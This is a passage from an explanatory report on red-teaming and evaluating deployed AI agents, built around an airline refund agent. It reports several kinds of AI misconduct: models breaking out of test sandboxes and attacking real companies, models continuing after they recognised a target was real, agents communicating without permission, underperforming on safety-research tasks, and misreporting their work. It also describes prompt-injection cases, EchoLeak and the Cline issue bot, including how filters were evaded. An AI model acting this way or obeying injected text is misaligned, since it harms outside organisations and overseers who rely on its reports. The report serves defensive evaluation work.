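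| Model | Developer | Success within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |

Anthropic puts most other developers' models between 24% and 53%. The two cards don't use exactly the same set of attacks, and not all the models had the same safeguards switched on, so the difference between 8.5% and 9.2% isn't meaningful. The improvement between generations is much larger. OpenAI's rate fell by more than two-thirds between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

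For Fable 5.1, a single try succeeded 0.1% of the time, based on only five successes in 7,124 runs. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded 4.1% of the time against agents that operate a computer through the screen, 0.3% against coding agents and 0.0% against agents that use tools. The airline's agent looks up bookings and pays refunds through tools, so it belongs to the group that was safest against these attacks.

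People developed these attacks against earlier models. Anthropic's card leaves out models that were targets in the recent competitions, because attacks made for a particular model make it look worse than the rest. This also means that nobody had tailored the attacks to Fable 5.1. In that respect its 1.0% is more like the 11% in CAISI's evaluation than the 81%, although Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on many models. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security, and it also runs tests in which the attacker keeps improving the attack. Those tests are harsher than real life in some ways, because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and try many times.

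OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in an internal test, up from 96.23%. This result isn't directly comparable with the 8.5% chance of failure, because the internal test used other attacks and counted each query separately. A buyer should find out how many tries a figure covers before comparing it with another supplier's.

### What a red-team report can prove

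If a tester gets the airline's refund agent to pay $400 by telling it a false story, the airline has proof that the agent has this fault, even if a thousand other attacks failed.

Finding no successful attacks is only weak evidence that an agent is resistant. The testers may have had only two days, known nothing about fares or relied on last year's attacks. UK AISI writes that expert red-teaming often covers fewer areas than automated tests and usually tries each scenario only once. It also considers the science too immature for an outside evaluator to certify a system as safe. A useful report therefore lists who the attackers were, what access they had, how long they spent and which routes of attack they did not test.

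Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the work of securing an AI system is never complete, and they borrow from computer security the more modest aim of making an attack cost more than it earns. The hours that testers needed to find a working attack may be a more useful measure of this than a success rate. If a skilled tester needs 40 hours to get one $499 refund, few thieves will bother. But if anyone can then copy the method in five minutes, the difficulty of finding it protects the airline only until someone publishes it.

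To estimate how many false claims the agent will pay, the airline needs to know how many customers will try to cheat it as well as how often they will succeed. Suppose the red team cheats the agent in 20% of its conversations. If one customer in 500 tries the same thing with equal skill, 1,000 requests a day will include about two attempts, and the agent will pay about two false claims every five days. But the airline can only guess how many customers will try, and the number could rise quickly once people learn that a method works.

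### The case for a wider kind of red-teaming

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent red-teaming exercises and research because it was unclear what the term means and what role red-teaming can play in regulation. They thought it could be valuable, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", protection that is mostly for show.

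Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the wider system, including the people who use it and the organisation that runs it. They also object that companies usually bring in a red team after they have built the product. Military red-teaming was meant to challenge a plan and its assumptions while there was still time to change them.

They propose red-teaming at two levels. At the lower level, testers attack the model much as they do now. At the higher level, a mixed group that might include engineers, lawyers, managers and specialists questions the project at seven stages, from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. At the airline, this group might ask at the first meeting why the agent needs to pay refunds itself when it could prepare them for an employee to approve. Later it might ask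 whether employees still notice fraud now that they see only the large refunds, and what will happen to the stored conversations when the airline replaces the agent.

Findings at each level should guide work at the other. If testers discover that the model believes forged documents, the group should reconsider whether to accept uploads. If the group learns that travel agencies will use the agent too, the testers should attack it in that role. Majumdar and colleagues also recommend pairing red-teaming with ordinary testing, watching for changes in behaviour after release, and studying risks that appear only when several agents interact. They want a shared system for reporting flaws, because an attack on one company's model may work on another's.

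The criticism applies less to Microsoft's team, which already tests whole products and imitates ordinary users. But that team is responsible only for finding risks, and other staff decide how to fix them. A group that can question the refund tool before anyone builds it could remove a danger that later testers could only measure.

Majumdar and colleagues argue for their framework but don't test whether it finds more faults than current practice. They acknowledge that the framework would require changes to how companies are organised, that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI, and that much of the necessary software doesn't exist yet. A wider definition makes the word "red-teamed" less informative in a sales brochure, because it could refer to a week of attacks on the finished agent or to a meeting about whether to build it. The airline would have to ask its supplier which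 took place.

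## Harm from attacks that nobody had tried before release

When an attack succeeds against a released system, the company may have never tested the system against attackers, tested it but missed the route the attacker took, or received a report of the weakness and done nothing. The right fix depends on which of these happened. A company that doesn't read the reports it already receives will gain little from hiring a red team, because the team's reports will go unread too.

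### Tay and the users who set out to spoil it

In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter, where anyone could write to it. Fortune (2016) reports that within 24 hours pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, drew it into offensive conversations, and Tay began posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down.

Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025) quotes Microsoft's explanation. Microsoft said it had waited until it was comfortable with how Tay dealt with users before inviting a larger group. It had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Microsoft's Peter Lee, who wrote the explanation, did not say what the oversight was, as Fortune noted at the time, so outsiders can't judge whether a competent tester would have tried the attack.

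Opening a system to more people gradually is a reasonable way to learn how ordinary users behave, but it works poorly for finding coordinated attacks, because the attackers may not turn up until everyone has access. On March 30, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while still working on it.

### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers that answers questions by searching their company's emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal some of this data by sending a single email. Instructions hidden in the email could make Copilot collect private information and send it to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft completed its fix in May and Aim Labs published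 its findings on June 11.

EchoLeak was a near miss. Microsoft said that no attacker had accessed users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. That claim rests on Microsoft's word, but nobody has identified a victim.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how the researchers got past a filter that Microsoft had built to catch hidden instructions, and then past a separate safeguard that removed links. The filter is evidence that Microsoft foresaw this kind of attack, but the public accounts of EchoLeak don't show what, if anything, the company's red team had tried on Copilot.

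Testers would have needed to invent little to try an attack like EchoLeak. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, had already seen similar data-stealing attacks on a dozen products and called EchoLeak an extended variant of them.

### The bug report that reached Cline's releases

Cline is an AI coding tool with millions of users. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can file a public bug report, called an issue. On December 21, 2025, they added a bot that used Anthropic's Claude to read and sort new issues. The bot could run commands on the computer it ran on.

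The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, found that instructions in an issue could make the bot run an attacker's commands, and that the attacker could go on from there to steal the tokens Cline used to publish its software. In a copy of Cline's project, the first part of the attack worked every time Khan tried it. Khan's record of what followed agrees with the company's own account, given by Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*:

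| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| January 8 to February 7 | Khan writes to a Cline developer, the chief executive and the security address, and gets only a ticket number |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the bot within 30 minutes and starts replacing its tokens |
| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan they hold working Cline tokens; Khan passes this on |
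| February 11 | Cline tells Khan it has replaced all the tokens |
| February 17 | Someone uses an old token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program |

Cline had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. It had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not display the exposed token.

The altered version was available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users hadn't asked for, and changed nothing else, but whoever held the token could have published something much worse. *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline says nobody took user data and rates the effect on users as low.

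Khan could not establish that the thief came in through the issue-sorting bot, but thought that was the most obvious path. Khan also noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly release job between January 31 and February 3, which may mark the break-in. If they do, Cline had about 30 days after the first report to prevent the break-in by removing the bot. Cline told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

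Neither account mentions an adversarial test of the bot before Cline deployed it. Khan's planted instruction worked on every attempt, so a tester who tried a similar one on a copy of the bot would very probably have found the vulnerability the same day.

### Image editing on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the sister company of the social network X. Since the spring of 2025, users had been able to tag @Grok under a post and ask it to edit a picture, and Grok posted the result in the same public thread. On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people. Within days, users were asking Grok to undress the women and children in these pictures, sometimes with harmless-sounding words that got past its filters.

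Estimates of the number of sexualised images differ because researchers counted different things. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, also counted images of men and children. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The same share of all 4.6 million images would be about 3 million. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of a different sample of over 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire.

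The nonprofit's total includes more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, an estimate based on only about 100 images in its sample. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000, before allowing for any mistakes by the AI that sorted the images. These studies measured what the images looked like and could not measure how many of the adults had consented, although a stranger who asks a chatbot to undress someone in a holiday photo presumably does not have that person's consent.

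The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated what the companies had done before the launch. Its findings, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), take no position on the number of images but conclude that X Corp. and xAI released the feature "without having properly assessed the risks". Both companies had written privacy impact assessments, which review how a product might harm people through their personal information. X Corp.'s assessment covered an older image model, and the company did not add the current one until March 2026, eight months after its release. X Corp. also claimed to have done a security assessment when it built Grok into X.

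xAI's review covered Grok in general and left out the @Grok account. The company argued that the account was only another way to reach an existing service, so it needed no separate assessment. The commissioner disagreed, because an image made on Grok's own website stays private unless the user shares it, while @Grok shows it to everyone who can see the thread. The same model did more harm in one deployed system than it would have done in the other.

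The review covered the risk that someone might use Grok's pictures for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the occasional sexualised deepfake, a realistic fake picture of a real person, as a "low" risk, partly because xAI limited how much people could do without logging in and so could ban those who misused the tool. The commissioner found that xAI had not considered that a large number of users might do this. Banning accounts one by one can work against a few offenders, but not once the practice becomes popular.

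X Corp. and xAI rejected the commissioner's conclusions and said they were taking all reasonable steps against such images. They also argued that users are mainly responsible for what they generate. The commissioner has no power to order changes or impose fines, according to the news release *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

EU law requires large platforms to assess the risks of a change and report to the European Commission before deploying it, if the change would have a critical effect on the platform's risks. The Commission is still investigating whether X did this for Grok's functions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports under that law mentioned Grok as a risk. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material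 on X as a "low risk item". In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its last update in October, and Ofcom had yet to decide, among other questions, whether X's risk assessment for illegal content was adequate.

A few employees could have tested the editing feature in an afternoon, using photographs of adult volunteers. They didn't need to know in advance the exact words that users later found to get past the filters. Many people found such words within days, which suggests that doing so was easy.

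### What each company had tested

| Case | What is on the record | Situation | What is not on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Microsoft admits it prepared for abuse and overlooked this attack | Missed the route | Which attack it overlooked, and how it had tested |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft had filters against hidden instructions, and the attack evaded them | Probably missed the route | Whether anyone attacked Copilot as a whole before release |
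| Cline | Cline admits it left a report unaddressed for 39 days | Report not acted on | Whether anyone attacked the bot before release |
| Grok | Canada's regulator found that the companies had not properly assessed the risks | Closest to no test | Whether anyone red-teamed the editing feature |

In all four cases, neither the company nor an official body has stated that nobody ran an adversarial test. The closest is the finding that X Corp. and xAI failed to do a proper risk assessment. But a risk assessment is a document about possible harms, and a company can run adversarial tests on its product without writing one.

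In early January, the @Grok account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" in a post quoted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). The chatbot writes the account's replies, so the post is poor evidence of what xAI knew or had tested, although some readers took it as an admission by the company.

Some cases may belong in more than one row. Cline ignored a report and may also have skipped the test that would have made the report unnecessary. *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) quotes an expert who said he had warned that Grok was "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised". If that warning reached xAI, the company also had a report that it did not act on. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That was probably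 too few to run the tests or answer the warnings.

### Why ordinary security testing misses these flaws

A conventional security test looks for software that does something its makers did not intend, such as accepting a wrong password or crashing on a damaged file. A scanner that searches code for errors would find none in what Cline's bot did, because the bot's job was to read the issue and run commands. GitHub let different automated jobs in the project share a store of temporary files, as it does for everyone, and the nightly release job reused those files to save time. The attack needed only some text in a bug report, which the model treated as an instruction.

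A review of the bot's permissions could also have been falsely reassuring. The bot could read Cline's code but not change it, and it held none of the publishing tokens. But it could reach them through the shared files, which were not on any list of its permissions.

Engineers cannot repair such a flaw as they would a faulty line of code. Microsoft's filter had to recognise hostile instructions among everything else people write in emails, and an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it gets through.

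Tay and Grok had a different weakness. Both were built to take requests from the public, so nobody had to hide an instruction in a document. Security testers usually check whether an outsider can get in, but here the public already had access. Finding the fault in Grok meant asking whether carrying out a user's request could hurt someone else, because the person in the photograph was not a user of the feature.

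Existing security methods are still useful for AI systems. Rizwan and Khan both stress that every technique in the Cline attack was already known and only the combination was new. By the time Khan went public, the company Aikido Security had described the same misconfiguration in other projects' bots. A reviewer who began by assuming that a stranger controlled the bot could have traced the path to the tokens with ordinary methods. Rizwan now makes that assumption, writing that giving such a bot shell access is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

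### Limits that would have contained each loss

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the design behind EchoLeak, in which a system can read private data, takes in text from outsiders and can send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. An office assistant has to read the company's files and outside email to be much use, so the ability to send data out is the easiest to give up. Microsoft could have stopped Copilot's answers from linking to or loading anything outside the customer's company, though users would then have gone without outside links and pictures. Microsoft did try to remove links, but the attackers got around it, so a block has to cover every route out and should not depend on recognising a suspicious link.

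The most important safeguard for Cline would have been a limit on what the bot could do. Khan recommended letting it read files and use the few GitHub functions it needed to sort issues, but not run commands. An attacker could then have made it mislabel a bug report, which a person can correct in seconds. Khan also advised keeping shared temporary files out of release jobs and giving the nightly test versions their own tokens, because the existing tokens could also publish to ordinary users. Cline has removed the bot and no longer keeps long-lived tokens for the registry where the altered version appeared. When Cline replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works.

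Microsoft could have kept Tay from learning directly from strangers, for example by having staff check new material before the chatbot used it. This would have slowed Tay's learning of new phrases, and that learning was much of the point of the experiment. Since Microsoft never explained the oversight, nobody outside the company can be sure that this restriction would have been enough to prevent the attack.

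Grok is the hardest to contain with a simple limit. If xAI had stopped @Grok from posting edited pictures in public threads, far fewer people would have seen them, but users could still have made the images on Grok's website and posted them themselves. Blocking edits to photographs of real people would have worked better, but it would also have prevented many harmless edits, and xAI would still have needed software to identify which pictures showed a real person.

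xAI chose narrower measures. On January 8, more than ten days after the companies had started their crisis procedure, it blocked requests to @Grok for sexualised pictures of identifiable people and restricted the account's image generation to paying subscribers. The block reached Grok's other versions on January 14. Reuters found that Grok continued to produce sexualised images of people even when the user stated that the subject had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). X Corp. later reported that violations had fallen by about half, but the Canadian commissioner objected that it had not said half of what. xAI had already told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made on its own app and website.

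The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend the image feature on all their products until they could show that the safeguards worked. The companies declined, calling a suspension unwarranted, but agreed to yearly outside audits.

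## What a passed evaluation cannot rule out

Suppose the airline's refund agent handles 1,000 test conversations without a mistake. It could still fail in up to about 0.3% of conversations, or 3,000 in a million.

### Zero failures in 1,000 tests

If the agent fails in a share p of conversations and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

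(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The true rate may be far below this bound, or even zero, but the airline can't tell from the test. At 1,000 requests a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean three failures daily. If one of the 1,000 test conversations fails, the bound rises to about 0.47%.

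The bound is also higher than the number of runs suggests if the tests aren't independent. An airline that runs 200 requests five times each may have 1,000 clean runs, but for a fault that always affects one kind of request, n is 200 and the bound is 1.5%. If the grader catches only 90% of failures, the airline also has to divide the bound by 0.9, which raises it further.

The Therac-25 in Tyler treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. By the same rule, that record was compatible with an overdose for up to one patient in 167. Counting treatments across all the machines gives a tighter bound, since 30,000 safe treatments would allow for up to one overdose in 10,000. But AECL had put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. If it meant the chance per treatment, supporting that figure by testing would have required 750 million treatments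 without the error.

### Why more testing stops helping

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure a very low failure rate by testing. Their example is a system, such as an aircraft's controls, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate well.

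Fixing bugs during testing doesn't reduce the testing time enough to make it practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed its first few bugs. Each successive bug caused failures less often than the one before, so it took longer to find. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

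Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that demonstrating that a system is very reliable is more often out of reach than building one. A manufacturer may have built software that fails once in a billion hours and still be unable to prove it by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that a requirement for this level of reliability in certain safety-critical systems prompted the original paper.

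A refund agent is easier to test than an aircraft. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to process it, could be tested to their standard in 16 days. An airline can also run many copies of its agent at once, so 300,000 test conversations are feasible, and if all of them succeed, the bound on its failure rate falls to one in 100,000. Checking the results is the expensive part, because people would need 15,000 hours to read all the transcripts at three minutes each.

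### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that records only success or failure doesn't show how likely an agent is to fail. An agent may pass on a request that it would fail once in 50 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the chance of failure for each request, either by running it many times or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. They then use the highest chances of failure in a small test to forecast the highest among a much larger number of requests.

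The forecast relies on a regularity in the extremes. If p is the failure chance of the worst request in a group, −ln p tends to shrink by the same factor each time the group becomes ten times larger. In this invented example the factor is two-thirds:

| Number of different requests | −ln p | Failure chance of the worst one | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Measured |
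| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten worst requests in the test, so an unusual sample can make the forecast inaccurate. They tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a standard bell-shaped distribution.

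If the airline forecasts that its worst request will fail 1% of the time, the true rate could easily be ten times lower or higher, at 0.1% or 10%. Even with that much error, the airline can use the forecast to spot possible trouble after a test with no failures. It could run each of its 1,000 requests 100 times and look most closely at the few on which the agent sometimes pays the wrong person.

### Changes after the test

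Both the 3/n bound and the forecasts assume that the test requests resemble the ones the agent will receive. Jones and colleagues studied larger numbers of requests but not different kinds, and they point out that attackers adapt and that people put models to new uses.

Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of requests from passengers and 5% of requests from travel agencies, and the airline tested it only on passengers. If the airline then opens the agent to agencies and they send a fifth of all requests, the failure rate becomes 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.08%. That is more than three times the bound from 1,000 clean tests, although nobody has changed the agent. A storm that cancels 400 flights in a day could have a similar effect, because the agent would face many more angry customers and complicated bookings.

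The airline may also change the system itself. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that new instructions can greatly shift a model's tendencies. A new tool can create a danger that didn't exist during the test. For example, if the airline lets the agent send confirmation emails to any address, the agent has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", even though the email tool might pass every test of whether it sends the right confirmation.

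The supplier can change the model without telling the airline, as the charity NEDA says happened with its chatbot Tessa. An update may improve the model overall but make it worse at the one thing a deployer relies on. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI also had to adjust the model because its resistance to jailbreaks had fallen. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed agents, reports that newer models can break working agents. An airline should therefore ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed and give notice before replacing it.

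### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently in a test than in real use because it recognises the test. OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in some difficult security exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use it in most runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra's result may not reflect its behaviour in real use, because its written reasoning mentioned how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra before its release, also found high rates of test recognition. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

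The way testers describe a task can also change the result. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published a study of GPT-6 Astra that used pairs of programming tasks. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the code in each pair was technically the same. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like AI safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol performed almost the same on both versions.

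Open refusals explain only a little of Astra's gap on safety research tasks. The gap was still 5 percentage points when OpenAI excluded them, and it shrank to 0.75 points when OpenAI also excluded every run in which the model had expressed an ethical doubt, even briefly. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI has not established the cause, but it considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence that the model was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research.

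Refunds are unlikely to raise such doubts, but security or medical work could. A company that uses AI for such work should word its test tasks as its staff would word the real ones. A deployer can also use the same grader on a sample of live conversations and compare the results with those from the test. If the agent breaks a rule in 0.2% of tests but 2% of comparable live conversations, the test result does not carry over to live use, whatever the reason.

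### Tests that did harm

In 2026 several companies found that models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. In some cases the model treated a real target as part of the exercise, which is the reverse of recognising that it is being tested.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The models were working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in an invented scenario and retrieve hidden information. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it builds into its public products,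 as is usual when testers want to measure a model's full ability.

| Model | What it did outside the test | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details from a company whose name matched the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | Decided that it was in a simulation and continued |
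| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

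In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but it changed its view in September. Its later assessment identifies two faults in the models: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

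A fault can be very rare across all tests but common in one situation that nobody has thought to test. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour as serious as the original incidents. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real. The incidents were also rare, occurring in six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including one. But when Anthropic recreated the main features of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs.

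Anthropic had earlier trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises in accepting that a task is impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, which was a faint hint of the problem, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic's staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took the harmful action in roughly 30% of the simulated runs. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

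Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, also in tests supplied by Irregular. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reports that the fictional targets shared names with real companies, and that Gemini guessed a password in one case and found working passwords online in the other two. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google says the model stopped each time and therefore does not consider the incidents misalignment. Meta disclosed a similar incident linked to Irregular. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* reports that Meta said its model had not escaped from a sealed environment or carried out a sophisticated attack. Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems on its side.

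Companies that use the same testing supplier can all be exposed to its mistakes. Butler and Finelli raise a similar objection to safety systems that run several separately written programs in case one fails, because engineers cannot assume that the programs will fail independently.

OpenAI's most serious case happened in its own test environment. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that in July, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes this partly to training that had rewarded cheating and partly to the models' persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 exercises. The agents also found ways to communicate without permission, and 93% of the exercises they discussed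 were among those 198.

Better isolation would not have prevented every case. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches*, UK AISI reported in August that agents in its tests had acted against real people and organisations, and that one had created fake online identities. The models were Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

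Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A tester can check the isolation by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before the model starts. The airline should make the same check on its copy of the bookings database, because a refund tool still connected to the real payment system could pay out real money during a test.

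### Evidence that arrives after release

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new system to a few users first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the airline's agent has a fault that affects 0.5% of requests and was not found in testing. If the agent handles 50 requests a day, the fault has a 97% chance of appearing within two weeks, and on average three or four requests will be mishandled in that time. If it handles all 1,000 daily requests, the average is about 70. The airline learns of the fault only if someone checks the results, because a customer who accepts a voucher may never discover that cash was available.

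OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which limited use worked as intended. A small number of staff used a model trained for long tasks, and it failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole task, and then restored limited access. The length of each stage also matters, because a few days can reveal a common fault but not one that appears only when customers claim refunds after a holiday. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of customers on September 3, 2026, with wider release planned over the following days.

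Monitoring continues once everyone has access. The airline can automatically compare every refund with the flight record, and people can read a random sample of conversations to find faults that no database would show. Monitoring prevents more harm the faster it works. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the security alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that when another OpenAI agent got online during training in September, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That is a great improvement, but it would still be too slow for a case like PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. A monitor can only prevent harm that fast by blocking the command before it runs.

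Monitors must also be tested. Anthropic tested several on the records of its first three incidents. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but an existing monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case, the most serious of the three.

Incident reports let one company learn from another's failures. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. Google notified the three companies whose systems Gemini had entered but decided that the incidents did not warrant public disclosure. They became public only in September. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs without a disclosed lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), and an outsider who took that as a sign of safer testing would have been wrong. Public records can also be out of date.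 *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, covers three affected organisations because it predates the disclosure of the fourth incident.

Each incident can become a new test. Anthropic has added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release checks, and the airline can add every wrong refund it discovers to its own. After any change to the model, instructions or tools, the 1,000 clean conversations are evidence only about the old system. For a small change, such as a reworded greeting, the airline can rerun just a smaller set that includes every past failure. For a new model or tool, it should rerun the full set and carry out another round of attacks.

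Retesting is useful only if a bad result can stop the change. OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests showed that the model, though better than its predecessor in some respects, sometimes acted without permission and misreported what it had done.

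## How often evaluations are skipped, and whether skipping them predicts harm

Nobody keeps a complete count of the AI systems that companies release without testing. Surveys put the share of systems or teams without a test anywhere from about 3% to 75%, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they accepted as a test.

### Agent teams without a benchmark

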